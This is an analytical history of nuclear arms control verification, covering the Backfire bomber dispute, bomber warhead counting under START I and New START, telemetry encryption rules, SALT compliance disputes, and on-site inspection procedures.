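Huisken argues that this structure virtually guaranteed that the Soviet Union would modernise its bombers and arm them with long-range cruise missiles. Just after the Vladivostok summit in 1974, Kissinger had predicted that the Soviet Union would probably give up bombers altogether. In February 1979 American officials disclosed that the Soviet Union was testing an ALCM over about 750 miles. The limits gave it no reason to stop this programme, but they may not have caused it. Huisken dates the Soviet commitment to about 1975 or 1976, before the two sides discussed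 the 1,320 and 1,200 limits in their final form, and the Soviet Union also had an American programme to imitate.

### The Backfire

The Tu-22M, which NATO called the Backfire, launched those Soviet missiles. It had two engines and swing wings, and was suited to attacking American aircraft carriers and targets in Europe. The two sides disputed whether it could also bomb the United States. If it could, the Americans wanted it counted. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the disputes over the Backfire and cruise missiles were both unresolved when President Carter took office in 1977.

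American analysts had to estimate the bomber's range from its appearance. By the mid-1970s satellite photographs could show details smaller than 30 centimetres, so analysts could measure the width of the fuselage and check the scale against a Tu-95 parked nearby. They then calculated the space inside, estimated how much of it held fuel, and added assumptions about the engines and the flight path. The measurements were good, but analysts could easily disagree about the later steps.

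The results, from an intelligence estimate of December 1976, were far apart:

| Who estimated | Range without refuelling |
|---|---|
| CIA and State Department | 3,525–4,150 nautical miles (6,528–7,686 km) |
| US Air Force | 5,400 nautical miles (10,001 km) |

A naval intelligence officer who reviewed the argument wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts." Older estimates had assumed that fuel filled most of the available space and that the engines were a version of those in the Soviet supersonic airliner. The CIA dropped these assumptions after obtaining new intelligence in the mid-1970s. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, objected strongly. The Space Review concludes that the true range was near the bottom of the CIA's estimate.

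Even knowing the Backfire's true range would not have settled whether it was a heavy bomber. A Heritage Foundation paper says the term was commonly used for bombers with an unrefuelled range of about 6,000 km, but calls this definition somewhat deceptive because range varies with payload and other factors. The CIA's lowest estimate was already above 6,000 km, yet the CIA thought the Backfire had only marginal ability to attack the United States. A bomber that has to return home without refuelling can reach a target at most half its range away, but it can reach much further if it flies one way or refuels in the air.

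Refuelling was the most visible part of the problem. Every Backfire seen up to 1976 had a probe for refuelling in flight, which supported the Air Force's view, but the Soviet Union had few tankers, which supported the CIA's. Most of the agencies thought that if Soviet leaders gave many Backfires an intercontinental mission, they would almost certainly improve the aircraft or deploy suitable new tankers first. Either step might have given the United States some warning.

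The negotiators left the Backfire out of the treaty and dealt with it in a separate statement, which Brezhnev handed to Carter on 16 June 1979. The Soviet Union said it would not extend the aircraft's radius of action enough to reach the United States, and did not intend to give it that ability by other means, including refuelling. The Soviet Union also said it would not raise the production rate, and Brezhnev confirmed that this would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential.

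The production promise was the easier one to monitor, since finished aircraft had to leave the factory. It was also generous, because 30 aircraft a year would have allowed the Soviet Union to build 195 in the six and a half years until SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985, more than the 156 heavy bombers it had declared. Actual output peaked at about 30 a year.

The promise on range was a much weaker rule. It gave no figure for the existing radius, and American agencies disagreed about the range by at least 1,250 nautical miles, so a modest improvement would have been hard to prove. It also restricted only changes to the aircraft, so it did not rule out one-way missions, which require no changes. In *Principal Findings* (1979), its report on monitoring SALT II, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence similarly judged that the United States could monitor most of the numerical limits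 with high or fairly high confidence, but that checking the quality of weapons was far more difficult.

Several senators attacked the omission. Harold Brown, the Defense Secretary, replied that the negotiators had set the Backfire aside in a series of compromises that also removed American nuclear weapons in Europe and Soviet heavy missiles from the bargaining, according to The Washington Post's *Brown Defends SALT II Before Its Critics on Senate Panel*. This is a fair explanation of why the aircraft was left out. Nothing visible on the Backfire showed that it could not reach the United States, and it would probably have failed a FROD test while it still had its refuelling probe.

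Another clause did restrict the Backfire somewhat. Any type of bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted as a heavy bomber, so the Backfire would have counted if the Soviet Union had deployed such missiles on it. The treaty made a temporary exception for aircraft other than heavy bombers that had tested long-range cruise missiles before 7 March 1979. They had to stop within six months after the treaty took effect unless they had functional differences. The clause names no aircraft, but it fits the Backfire tests that American officials had disclosed that February.

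After the 1979 assurances, an American report, *Soviet noncompliance*, still listed both the Backfire's intercontinental capability and its production rate among the issues under SALT II. According to The Space Review, the Soviet Union later agreed to leave the refuelling probes off the aircraft. This was closer to a FROD than the 1979 assurances were, because an aircraft without a probe can't refuel in flight until someone refits it.

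### Counting half the missiles in START I

START I's limit of 6,000 warheads included bomber weapons, so the negotiators had to decide how many warheads to count for each bomber. They deliberately chose numbers much lower than the bombers' capacity. SALT II had used capacity, averaging cruise missiles across a fleet.

Article III of START I, in the copy published by the human rights group Equipo Nizkor, counted a bomber equipped for long-range nuclear air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) as ten warheads if it was American and eight if it was Soviet. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one. Article V allowed the United States to equip a bomber for up to 20 long-range nuclear ALCMs and the Soviet Union for up to 16, twice as many as the treaty counted.

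The discount applied only to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet ALCM bombers. Each one beyond that counted at the largest number of missiles for which any bomber of the same type and variant was equipped. If the United States had equipped 160 bombers for 20 ALCMs each, they would have counted as:

150 × 10 + 10 × 20 = 1,700 warheads, with a capacity of 3,200.

The discount could therefore leave uncounted at most 1,500 American missiles (150 × 10) and 1,440 Soviet ones (180 × 8). These totals are so close that the negotiators probably intended them to balance.

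Because an ALCM bomber counted for eight or ten times as much as one with bombs, each side had a reason to pass off ALCM bombers as ordinary ones. START I used a type rule to prevent this. If one bomber of a type was equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, all bombers of that type counted as equipped, except those that were not equipped and looked different from those that were. If no bomber of a type had ever launched such a missile in a test, none of that type counted as equipped.

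The treaty added restrictions on where the aircraft and their missiles could be:

- ALCM bombers, other nuclear bombers and bombers with only non-nuclear weapons had to use separate air bases.
- A state could not keep long-range nuclear ALCMs at a base for either of the other two groups, and had to store them at least 100 km away.
- A bomber that had given up its ALCMs could not get them back, and one converted to non-nuclear weapons could not return to a nuclear role.

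An inspector or satellite analyst who found an ALCM at the wrong base would have evidence of a violation without knowing which aircraft it was for. The ban on reconversion partly made up for the weakness of a visible label, because a state could not lawfully switch a bomber back and forth as its plans changed. START I also allowed inspections of converted bombers, which normally moved to their new category when the inspection was complete or the 20 days allowed for it had passed.

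Bombers with only non-nuclear weapons did not count towards the 6,000-warhead limit. Each side could have no more than 75 such bombers, including training aircraft and former bombers. The list of Soviet heavy bombers again omitted the Backfire and included only the Tu-95 and the newer Tu-160.

### Why bomber weapons counted for less

The main reason for the discount was the fear of a surprise attack. A ballistic missile can cross between the two countries in about half an hour, and nobody can call it back. A bomber takes many hours, may be detected on the way, and can turn back. Bombers are therefore poorly suited to destroying the other side's missiles in their silos before they can launch. *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, quotes the former American diplomat Steven Pifer describing preferential treatment for bombers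 as a central feature of American arms control policy for some 40 years.

A counting rule based on this argument measures danger as well as quantity. If bomber weapons count for less than missile warheads under the limit, each side has a reason to shift towards bombers. START I reinforced this with a separate limit of 4,900 on ballistic missile warheads. A side at that limit could use the remaining 1,100 of its 6,000 attributed warheads only for bombers, for example 100 ALCM bombers counted at ten each and another 100 bombers counted at one each.

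Cruise missiles fit the argument less well than bombs do. Huisken describes an American design that flew at about 530 miles an hour, so it would take almost four hours to cover 2,000 miles. But it could fly less than 200 feet above the ground, and on radar it looked about as large as a seagull, a thousandth of the size of a B-52. The long flight gives the defender no extra time if radar doesn't detect the missile. This may help explain why START I discounted ALCMs by half but counted a whole load of bombs as one warhead. A bomber carrying bombs also has to fly through air defences to reach each target, while one carrying ALCMs can stay outside them.

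### One warhead for every bomber

New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one, whether it carried bombs or cruise missiles. The effect is easiest to see with a fleet of 60 bombers:

| Fleet of 60 bombers | Capacity | START I count | New START count |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, all with 20 ALCMs | 1,200 | 600 | 60 |
| Soviet or Russian, all with 16 ALCMs | 960 | 480 | 60 |
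| American, 40 with 20 ALCMs and 20 with 16 bombs | 1,120 | 420 | 60 |

The START I count for the mixed fleet is 40 × 10 + 20 × 1, and the load of 16 bombs is an assumption for the example. In the first row, New START counted one weapon for every 20 the fleet could carry. A side with those 60 bombers could also have had 1,490 warheads on missiles, for a total of 2,690 weapons under a limit of 1,550.

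These are maximums, and a real fleet would have fewer weapons ready because some aircraft are always under repair and a state may not own enough missiles to fully arm the rest. In March 2010, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads but would count as having 1,650, while Russia had about 2,600 but would count as having 1,740. The rule would leave roughly 450 American and 860 Russian weapons uncounted. Kristensen called the count "fake" and pointed to the Engels base near Saratov, where 36 bombers would count as 36 weapons even though there might be hundreds in the bunkers.

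Kristensen compared this with the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads. Under that treaty, the United States had counted bomber weapons that were on aircraft or stored at bomber bases, and over the previous five years it had moved many of them to central storage. New START removed the incentive to move them, because the count no longer depended on how many weapons were stored at a base.

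American officials wanted to count the actual weapons, but Kristensen and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation both report that Russia refused. Under New START, an inspector could count the warheads on a missile, but a bomber's weapons were kept in storage. To count them, the inspector would have had to enter the bunkers, and Kristensen says Russia would not allow it. The Center says Russia may also have objected because it had never regarded stored weapons as deployed. Without inspections, the two sides had to pick a number, and they agreed to count each bomber as one warhead.

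The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the compromise partly by disputing what "deployed" means. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers in peacetime, so counting one per aircraft overstated the number loaded. Satellites could still track the bombers, and the United States had learned from 15 years of START I what Russian aircraft could carry. The Center also argued that any advantage belonged to the United States, which had more nuclear bombers. Kristensen's estimates, which compare the weapons available for the bombers rather than the aircraft, suggest that Russia had the advantage, with almost twice as many Russian weapons uncounted as American ones.

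The Center is right that no weapons were loaded on an ordinary day, but crews can load bombers in a crisis, so the daily load is a poor thing to count. Kristensen reasonably asked why, if inspections were impossible, the number could not be ten, as in START I, or 12, the middle of the range that American and Russian bombers could carry. Either number would have required no more access than counting each bomber as one weapon did.

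Counting each bomber as one warhead also weakened the original reason for the discount. New START had no separate limit on ballistic missile warheads, so a side could use for missiles any part of the total warhead limit that its bombers did not take up. A side with 60 bombers could have had 950 missile warheads if each bomber counted as ten, but 1,490 if each counted as one. The discount was meant to favour slow weapons, yet it left room for 540 more fast ones. Kristensen doubted that Russia would use much of this room, because it was retiring its older missiles.

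## Bans on concealment, missile test data and compliance disputes

A counting rule works only if the other side can see what is being counted. If one government had roofed over its silos or hidden its missile tests, the other would have had to take its numbers on trust. The two sides therefore agreed to keep their forces visible and set up a commission to deal with suspected violations.

### Duties that kept weapons visible

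The 1972 agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means. Either side could develop anti-satellite weapons but not use them against satellites that monitored the agreements. In 1975, press reports alleged that Soviet lasers had blinded American satellites. The State Department attributed the radiation the satellites detected to large fires at broken gas pipelines, according to a report reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) questioned this explanation because the radiation was at least ten times as intense as that from a missile launch or a natural fire.

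A second duty barred deliberate concealment that impeded verification, but it did not require either side to change its current construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul practices. A navy that had always fitted out submarines under cover could continue to do so. When Americans complained about canvas and planking over Soviet submarine yards, the Soviet Union replied that the coverings were standard practice and predated SALT. The Heritage Foundation argued that the exception "virtually invites circumvention".

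SALT II kept the exception but extended the ban on concealment to missile tests, including attempts to hide which launcher a missile belongs with, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. Without this extension, a state could have tested a MIRVed missile while leaving observers unsure which type of launcher to count.

SALT II also required an agreed database, so the United States no longer had to rely on its own estimate of Soviet launchers. Both sides declared their forces in ten categories and had to update the figures at least twice a year. A photograph showing more launchers than a side had declared would be evidence of a false declaration, even if the total was within the limits.

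The duty to give notice of launches was narrower. Each side had to announce planned ICBM launches, except single launches that would stay within its own territory. A single Soviet test launch that ended on the Kamchatka Peninsula, in the Soviet far east, therefore needed no notice. Senator John Glenn of Ohio considered a reservation to close this gap, according to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*.

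### How test flights supplied the numbers

Radar could count the RVs that a missile released, and the bus's movements provided a check on the count. Throw-weight was harder to determine. *SALT II: Verification* (Milburn and Watman, Ohio State University, 1979) explains that analysts could calculate it from telemetry, such as data on fuel flow.

The basic physics is simple. Above the atmosphere, an engine's thrust is roughly the rate at which it burns fuel multiplied by the speed of its exhaust. Dividing the thrust by the acceleration that the missile's instruments record gives the mass:

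mass = fuel flow × exhaust speed ÷ acceleration.

Suppose an engine burns 100 kg of fuel a second and expels it at 2,800 metres per second. If the acceleration is 56 metres per second squared just before the engine stops, the missile's mass at that moment is 5,000 kg. If the empty final stage weighs 1,400 kg, the throw-weight is 3,600 kg.

Small errors in this calculation matter because SALT II treated an ICBM as a new type if its throw-weight differed from an existing type's by more than 5 per cent. If the estimate of fuel flow is 5 per cent too high, the mass comes out 250 kg too high, which is 7 per cent of the throw-weight. An analyst without good telemetry could therefore easily misclassify a missile.

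Repeated tests gave analysts more than one chance to get the data. American sensors might miss some flights, but analysts would judge each missile on its whole test programme. In April 1979, after the United States lost two listening posts in Iran, Harold Brown said that a new system needed about 20 test flights. He later told the Senate that it needed 20 to 30. In a statement printed with the New York Times' *Brown Sees Pact to Curtail Arms Verifiable by '80* (1979), he said that full recovery would take until 1983 or 1984, but that the United States could regain enough capacity to verify SALT II in about a year.

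This argument works well for scattered gaps. If sensors had a 30 per cent chance of recording each flight, the chance of missing all 20 would be less than one in a thousand (0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008). But the loss of a listening post can remove the same part of every flight, and more tests do not fill that gap. Milburn and Watman's estimate of the odds of cheating has a similar weakness. They assume a 50 per cent chance of detection at each of four stages, from development to deployment, which leaves a 6 per cent chance of escaping all four. That figure is right only if the stages are independent, and a state that can hide one stage may be good at hiding the others.

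Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, withheld judgment on the treaty partly because of the Iranian posts. After intelligence briefings in Washington, he told senators that no militarily significant violation could escape detection, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The SALT II Treaty* (1979).

### The SALT II rule on encryption

A state could deny the other side this evidence by encrypting its telemetry. SALT II left each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information", including encryption, but prohibited deliberately denying telemetry when doing so impeded verification of the treaty.

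The distinction made some sense, because engineers also collect data that have no bearing on arms limits, such as how a warhead's fuse behaves. But an outsider who cannot read an encrypted channel cannot show whether it carries data on the fuse or on fuel flow. To complain convincingly, the United States might have had to say which readings it needed, which would have shown Soviet engineers what American equipment could intercept and what to hide next.

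Sidney Graybeal, a former American commissioner on the body that handled SALT disputes, saw this danger but defended the vague wording. He told the Senate committee that a precise list of protected channels would have exposed American methods, and that general language left more room to challenge Soviet behaviour. Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the negotiations, disagreed. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he says the United States gave in to a "Catch 22" when it made its December 1978 concession on encryption.

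Graybeal was right that vague language makes complaints easier to raise, but it also makes them harder to settle. The treaty did not say how much missing data would impede verification, so each government could apply its own standard and believe it was complying.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Compliance disputes went to the Standing Consultative Commission (SCC), which the two governments created in December 1972. Each appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. The SCC had no judge, so it could settle a question only if both sides agreed.

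Most of its work was more routine, such as writing procedures for dismantling launchers. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that compliance questions took up only a small fraction of the time. Each side's complaints received roughly equal attention because the Soviet delegation insisted on it. If Soviet activities got too much attention, he said, the Soviets would find an American activity to discuss.

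The SCC met in private. Graybeal thought privacy allowed the two sides to clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders concluded that a treaty was collapsing. Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that it also meant the public heard specific charges of cheating but only general assurances in reply. The United States did publish a summary of the compliance record in February 1978, and the Soviet Union objected.

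### Disputes under SALT I

In 1973 American intelligence discovered new silos of an unusual design at Soviet missile fields. The Heritage Foundation reported that there were about 150, with blow-away doors and suspension equipment like those of launchers. If they were launchers, they would have violated the ban on new ICBM silos. The Soviet Union said they were hardened launch-control facilities, from which crews would fire missiles in other silos. After discussions in 1975 and 1976 and a review of its intelligence, the United States accepted this explanation in early 1977. Even the Heritage Foundation thought it implausible that Moscow would try to hide 150 illegal missiles this way, though it asked what had happened to the old control facilities.

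The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about covers over American Minuteman silos. From 1973 crews used prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet while they modernised and strengthened the silos. Between four and twelve were in place at a time, for ten days to four weeks each. The United States said the shelters only kept out the weather, but they also hid the work from Soviet satellites. Graybeal called this the only real and legitimate Soviet complaint.

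In 1977 the United States reduced the shelters by almost half, but in November 1978 Soviet negotiators complained that the shelters made it even harder to distinguish silos for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the Minuteman III. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and SALT II banned shelters over silos if they impeded verification.

The clearest breach concerned the old launchers that the Soviet Union had to retire in exchange for submarine tubes above 740. Procedures that the SCC completed in 1974 gave the Soviet Union four months from the start of a new submarine's sea trials to finish dismantling the old launchers. By early 1976 it had missed that deadline for 41 of the 51 launchers it had to dismantle.

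Soviet officials admitted the delay before the United States could raise it. They promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more replacement submarines on sea trials until then. The State Department says they kept both promises. The columnist Jack Anderson, whose article senators discussed at the hearing, wrote that American intelligence found that the work was not finished until October.

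Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only violation he knew of. Raymond McCrory of the CIA said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more *operational* launchers than the agreement allowed. Muskie asked whether breaking procedures written to protect an agreement was at least a technical breach of it. McCrory left that to the lawyers, but Graybeal confirmed that the procedures were legally binding.

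An earlier episode showed the value of Soviet declarations. In 1975 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to report six submarine tubes above 740, but it reported 23. The analysts checked again and found the Soviet figure correct. By then the Soviet Union had begun dismantling 34 old launchers, so it was not over the limit.

The State Department's report also covers several smaller disputes:

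| Complaint | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| American: a radar for the SA-5 air-defence missile tracked ballistic missiles in 1973–74, possibly to develop a missile defence | The Soviet Union had not tested air-defence radars for this purpose, and the treaty allowed their use for range safety | The activity stopped soon after the complaint |
| American: a new missile-defence radar appeared on Kamchatka in 1975, outside the known test ranges for such equipment | A test range with radar already existed there in 1972 | Both sides recognised Kamchatka as a test range |
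| American: a large net covered a test silo in 1977 | The Interim Agreement did not apply to this work | The Soviet Union removed the net |
| Soviet: the United States had not fully dismantled 177 old Atlas and Titan I launchers | They were obsolete and had been out of service since 1966 | SALT II exempted them |
| Soviet: a new radar on Shemya Island, Alaska, might be part of a missile defence | It was for verification, early warning and tracking objects in space | The United States believed it had removed the concern |
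| Soviet: the United States had not dismantled a missile-defence site at Malmstrom exactly as agreed | American officials showed photographs from before and after | The Soviet Union apparently accepted this |

### Whether loose wording invited evasion

Melvin Laird, a former Defense Secretary, accused the Soviet Union of flagrant and repeated violations. The Heritage Foundation, making a more careful argument, suggested that terms in SALT I were vague because the Soviet Union had refused definitions that would have restricted weapons it was developing. It could then exploit the gaps without violating the text.

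The official finding was that SALT I had worked. Buchheim told the committee that in every case either the Soviet Union had stopped the activity or later information had allayed American concerns. He added that none of the activities had affected the strategic balance.

The SS-19 missile is the best evidence for the critics. The Soviet Union had never accepted the definition of a heavy missile that the United States announced in 1972. It replaced SS-11s, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with SS-19s of about 100 cubic metres. American intelligence did not find that the silos had grown beyond the agreed limit.

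Graybeal said that nobody should have expected the limit on silos to keep out the SS-19. The limit was meant to stop the Soviet Union from putting the much larger SS-9 into SS-11 silos, and it did. But some officials had suggested to Congress that the American statement would also control the size of light missiles. Washington therefore caused part of the problem by presenting a statement as if it were a limit.

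SALT II replaced the vague terms with numbers. A silo's volume could grow by no more than 32 per cent, and any new missile heavier than the SS-19 counted as heavy. These rules were clearer, but the second set its threshold at a missile the United States had tried to prevent.

The SA-5 case also gives the critics some support. According to the Heritage Foundation, the Soviet Union carried out more than a dozen of the suspect radar tests before the United States formally complained, enough to collect the data it wanted. The State Department replied that a working missile defence would have needed far more tests, as well as visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system. If both accounts are right, the SCC may have stopped the programme only after it had served its purpose, though the programme probably did not threaten the treaty.

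The Soviet record was better where the two sides had agreed on a number and on when a weapon began to count. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had 64 modern missile submarines, two more than allowed. The Carter administration replied that the extra submarines had not begun sea trials, so they did not yet count. This rule was generous to a state that was building submarines quickly, but both sides could apply it.

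Buchheim and Graybeal both had an interest in defending the SCC, and the committee's published record omits passages that the government kept secret. But Graybeal had retired by 1979 and was willing to call the late dismantling a violation. His evidence supports the official finding on what SALT I required. The SS-19 supports the critics' complaints about what the agreement left out.

### The SS-16 and its smaller relative

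SALT II banned the Soviet Union from producing, testing or deploying the SS-16, a light ICBM with a single warhead, during the treaty's term. The missile posed a difficulty because it resembled the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile that SALT II did not limit. Milburn and Watman explain that the SS-20 consisted of the first two of the SS-16's three stages, and that the two missiles used identical mobile launchers.

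The Soviet Union could therefore have deployed SS-20s legally, stored third stages elsewhere and later turned the missiles into ICBMs. The State Department said in 1979 that the SS-20 could reach western Alaska from its likely bases, but not the 48 contiguous states. It noted that adding another stage would extend this range, but had no evidence that this had been done.

Applying the treaty's type rule to the SS-16's launcher could have brought every SS-20 launcher into the total, although the negotiators had left intermediate-range missiles out. Exempting the SS-20 would have let the Soviet Union hide SS-16s. The treaty banned the SS-16, so the United States no longer had to tell the two missiles apart.

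The wording of the ban strongly suggests that this overlap was the main reason for it. The ban is attached to a clause against converting launchers of shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers. It also forbids production of the SS-16's third stage, its reentry vehicle and the device for targeting that vehicle, the parts needed to convert an SS-20 into an ICBM. A general wish to restrict mobile ICBMs is a weaker explanation, because a temporary protocol already banned their deployment until the end of 1981.

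The overlap better explains why Washington wanted the ban than why Moscow accepted it. The SS-16 was a poor missile. According to Milburn and Watman, its last tests were several years earlier and had all failed, so the Soviet Union probably lost little by giving it up. They put the chance of a secret stock of third stages at "nil", because Soviet commanders would have had to rely on a virtually untested weapon. This goes too far, since tests of the SS-20 would have shown whether the first two stages worked.

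### The charges of the 1980s and the START I telemetry rule

In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report accusing the Soviet Union of seven arms control violations. Several concerned the unratified SALT II. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, examined five of the charges.

One charge was that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed the SS-16 at Plesetsk, a test range in northern Russia. A list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record puts the number at 100 to 200 missiles. The administration called the deployment only a "probable" violation because the evidence was ambiguous. The identical launchers made such a charge difficult to prove from photographs.

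The same list also alleges that the Soviet Union was encrypting 95 to 100 per cent of its telemetry. If so, the encryption almost certainly covered data relevant to the treaty. Pike and Rich report that Moscow had offered to resolve the issue, but the two sides still had to agree on which data were needed for verification.

The dispute over the SS-25 shows why those data mattered. The Soviet Union had used its allowance of one new type of ICBM for the SS-24. It said the SS-25, a mobile missile first tested in 1983, was a modernised version of the old SS-13. The United States replied that the throw-weight had grown by far more than the permitted 5 per cent, which made the SS-25 a second new type. The Soviet Union disputed the American figure for the SS-13, and its encryption of SS-25 test data made the two missiles harder to compare.

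The United States also argued that the SS-25 would break the treaty even if the Soviet description were correct, because its single reentry vehicle weighed less than half its throw-weight. The two sides never agreed. The Soviet Union began deploying the missile in 1985, and START I later listed it and the SS-13 as separate types, each with one warhead.

START I also made disputes over encryption easier to settle, because an analyst who found an encrypted channel no longer had to show that it contained anything important. With limited exceptions, Article X required each side to broadcast all telemetry from its ICBM and SLBM tests, and it barred encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access. After each test, the side that conducted it had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them.

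## From attributed warheads to inspected warheads

A crew could physically load a missile with more warheads than START I attributed to it, so the treaty let each side inspect a sample of the other's deployed missiles. New START, which took effect in February 2011, used similar inspections for the harder task of counting the reentry vehicles (RVs) actually on each missile.

### A START I inspection, step by step

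Each side could carry out up to ten RV inspections a year. At a silo base, an inspection went roughly like this:

1. The team flew to an agreed airport in the host country and only then named the base it wanted to visit. Soon afterwards, the host had to stop moving missiles there.
2. At the base, the team chose one deployed missile.
3. The inspectors looked over the area around the launcher so that they knew where each structure and vehicle stood. Under the US State Department's *Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, they could then keep the upper edge of the silo in constant view, along with any vehicle or temporary shelter the crew used. This let them make sure that nobody took an RV away.
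4. The crew exposed the front section of the missile, either in the silo or after removing it. They could put a cover over the RVs to hide their shape.
5. The inspectors viewed the covered front section. Procedures for the Trident II submarine missile, published by the US Department of Defense, allowed them 15 minutes.
6. In their report, the inspectors answered a yes-or-no question about whether the missile had more RVs than the treaty attributed to it.

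An inspection could expose an overloaded missile, but it did not change the count. A Minuteman III with an attributed number of three passed inspection whether it carried one, two or three RVs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that START I inspections verified only that a missile did not exceed its attributed number.

Inspectors did not learn what was inside an RV, so they could not tell a real warhead from a dummy of the same shape. This hardly mattered for checking an upper limit, because a dummy that counted as a warhead only used up its owner's allowance. Decoys and other objects that the host said were not RVs were a bigger problem. The escort had to satisfy the inspectors that this was true, but the treaty did not say how.

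The covers were another difficulty. A loose cover on an SS-25, which counted as one warhead, might have hidden a second RV, while a tight one could have revealed the RV's shape. In February 2005, when START I was more than ten years old, the United States demonstrated a device at its submarine base at Kings Bay, Georgia, for measuring whether crews always fitted the Trident II cover in the same way. Russia held a demonstration for the SS-25 a year later. The US Department of Defense published a procedure for inspectors to measure the SS-25's cover and check that its rigid rear part was in place.

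### How New START counted

New START set three limits, which both sides had to meet by February 2018. The 2011 figures come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and the 2022 figures are the last that both sides published under the treaty.

| What counted | Limit | US, Feb 2011 | Russia, Feb 2011 | US, Sept 2022 | Russia, Sept 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,420 | 1,549 |
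| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 | 659 | 540 |
| Deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 | 800 | 759 |

The limit of 800 covered empty silos and the tubes of submarines under repair, so neither side could keep a large reserve of launchers ready to fill. According to the Arms Control Association, the two sides monitored spare missiles but did not limit them, and they did not track warheads after removal from launchers. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that treaties of this kind left out stored warheads because negotiators were mainly concerned about a surprise attack, which could not use warheads stored in bunkers.

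Verification started with declarations. Each side gave the other a database of its forces, updated it every six months and sent notices of changes in between. Each missile, launcher and bomber also had a unique identifier. If an inspector found a missile that the database listed at another base, or a missile with no identifier, the declaration was false.

Each side could make 18 inspections a year, with as little as 32 hours' notice of a team's arrival. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight covered non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the host first told the inspectors how many RVs were on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its RVs. The host therefore had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one they would check. If they found two RVs on a missile declared to carry one, the declaration was false.

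Inspecting one missile gives a small sample, but the chance of catching a violation grows with each inspection. Suppose a state secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles. An inspector who picks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of choosing an overloaded missile. The chance of finding at least one is 65 per cent over ten inspections (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 96 per cent over 30. Even one discovery would have been hard to explain. The real odds of detection would have been lower, because some of the ten yearly inspections went to bomber bases.

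This method also removed some of START I's restrictions. A state no longer had to keep missiles with different loads at separate bases, because inspectors received a warhead count for each missile. Test data mattered less, since the count no longer depended on what a missile type had carried in tests. New START required the two sides to exchange telemetry for no more than five launches a year.

### How much of the fall was real

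The last START I declaration, for July 2009, attributed 5,916 warheads to the United States and 3,897 to Russia. In the first New START declaration, 19 months later, the totals were 1,800 and 1,537. Most of this drop came from the new counting rules.

Missile and bomber warheads have to be separated to see this. START I attributed 4,864 missile warheads to the United States and 3,289 to Russia, and the rest were on bombers. For 2011, Kristensen, in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*, subtracts one warhead for each of 144 American and 76 Russian bombers, which leaves 1,656 and 1,461 on missiles. Independent researchers had estimated that in 2009 the missiles really carried about 1,700 American and 1,930 Russian warheads. The fall then breaks down roughly as follows:

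| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in the count | 4,116 | 2,360 |
| Fall in bomber warheads, mostly from the new rule | 908 | 532 |
| Missile warheads actually removed after 2009 | about 50 | about 470 |
| Missile warheads that dropped out because the rules changed | about 3,160 | about 1,360 |

On these figures, warheads removed from missiles between the two declarations account for about 1 per cent of the American fall and 20 per cent of the Russian one. The Russian estimate is rougher because researchers had mostly multiplied the number of missiles by the largest load each could carry. Kristensen's estimate of Russian missile warheads in 2011 was off by 122.

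The United States had made real cuts before 2009, but the START I warhead count did not reflect most of them. The 288 deployed US Trident II missiles carried about 1,152 warheads, or four each. START I attributed eight to each missile, which would have given a total of 2,304.

START I also counted launchers that no longer held missiles. Its final total for Russia was 809 deployed missiles and bombers. Kristensen gives 630 for the same date, close to independent estimates of the weapons in service. The other 179 were probably launchers that Russia had emptied but not yet destroyed.

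Although New START's count was more accurate, the public learned less from it. START I had produced detailed public data on each side's forces, but the first New START release had only six numbers. Kristensen called this a step back because outsiders could no longer see which Russian missiles had gone.

Russia was already below New START's warhead limit when the treaty took effect, so it did not have to remove any warheads. By 2022 it had 12 more than in 2011. This supports the view in *Lamentations for the New START Treaty are immaterial*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), that the treaty never hindered Russia's modernisation programme. But the treaty did stop Russia from adding more than a handful of warheads, at least while inspectors could check.

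### Accuracy and access

Gaines had described the trade-off in 1991, when considering a treaty to follow START I. If negotiators kept attributed numbers, inspectors would seldom have to count warheads. A limit on the warheads actually deployed would be harder to verify. A limit on all warheads, including those in storage, would be harder still, because inspectors would have to track weapons-grade material from production on and account for everything a country had made in the past.

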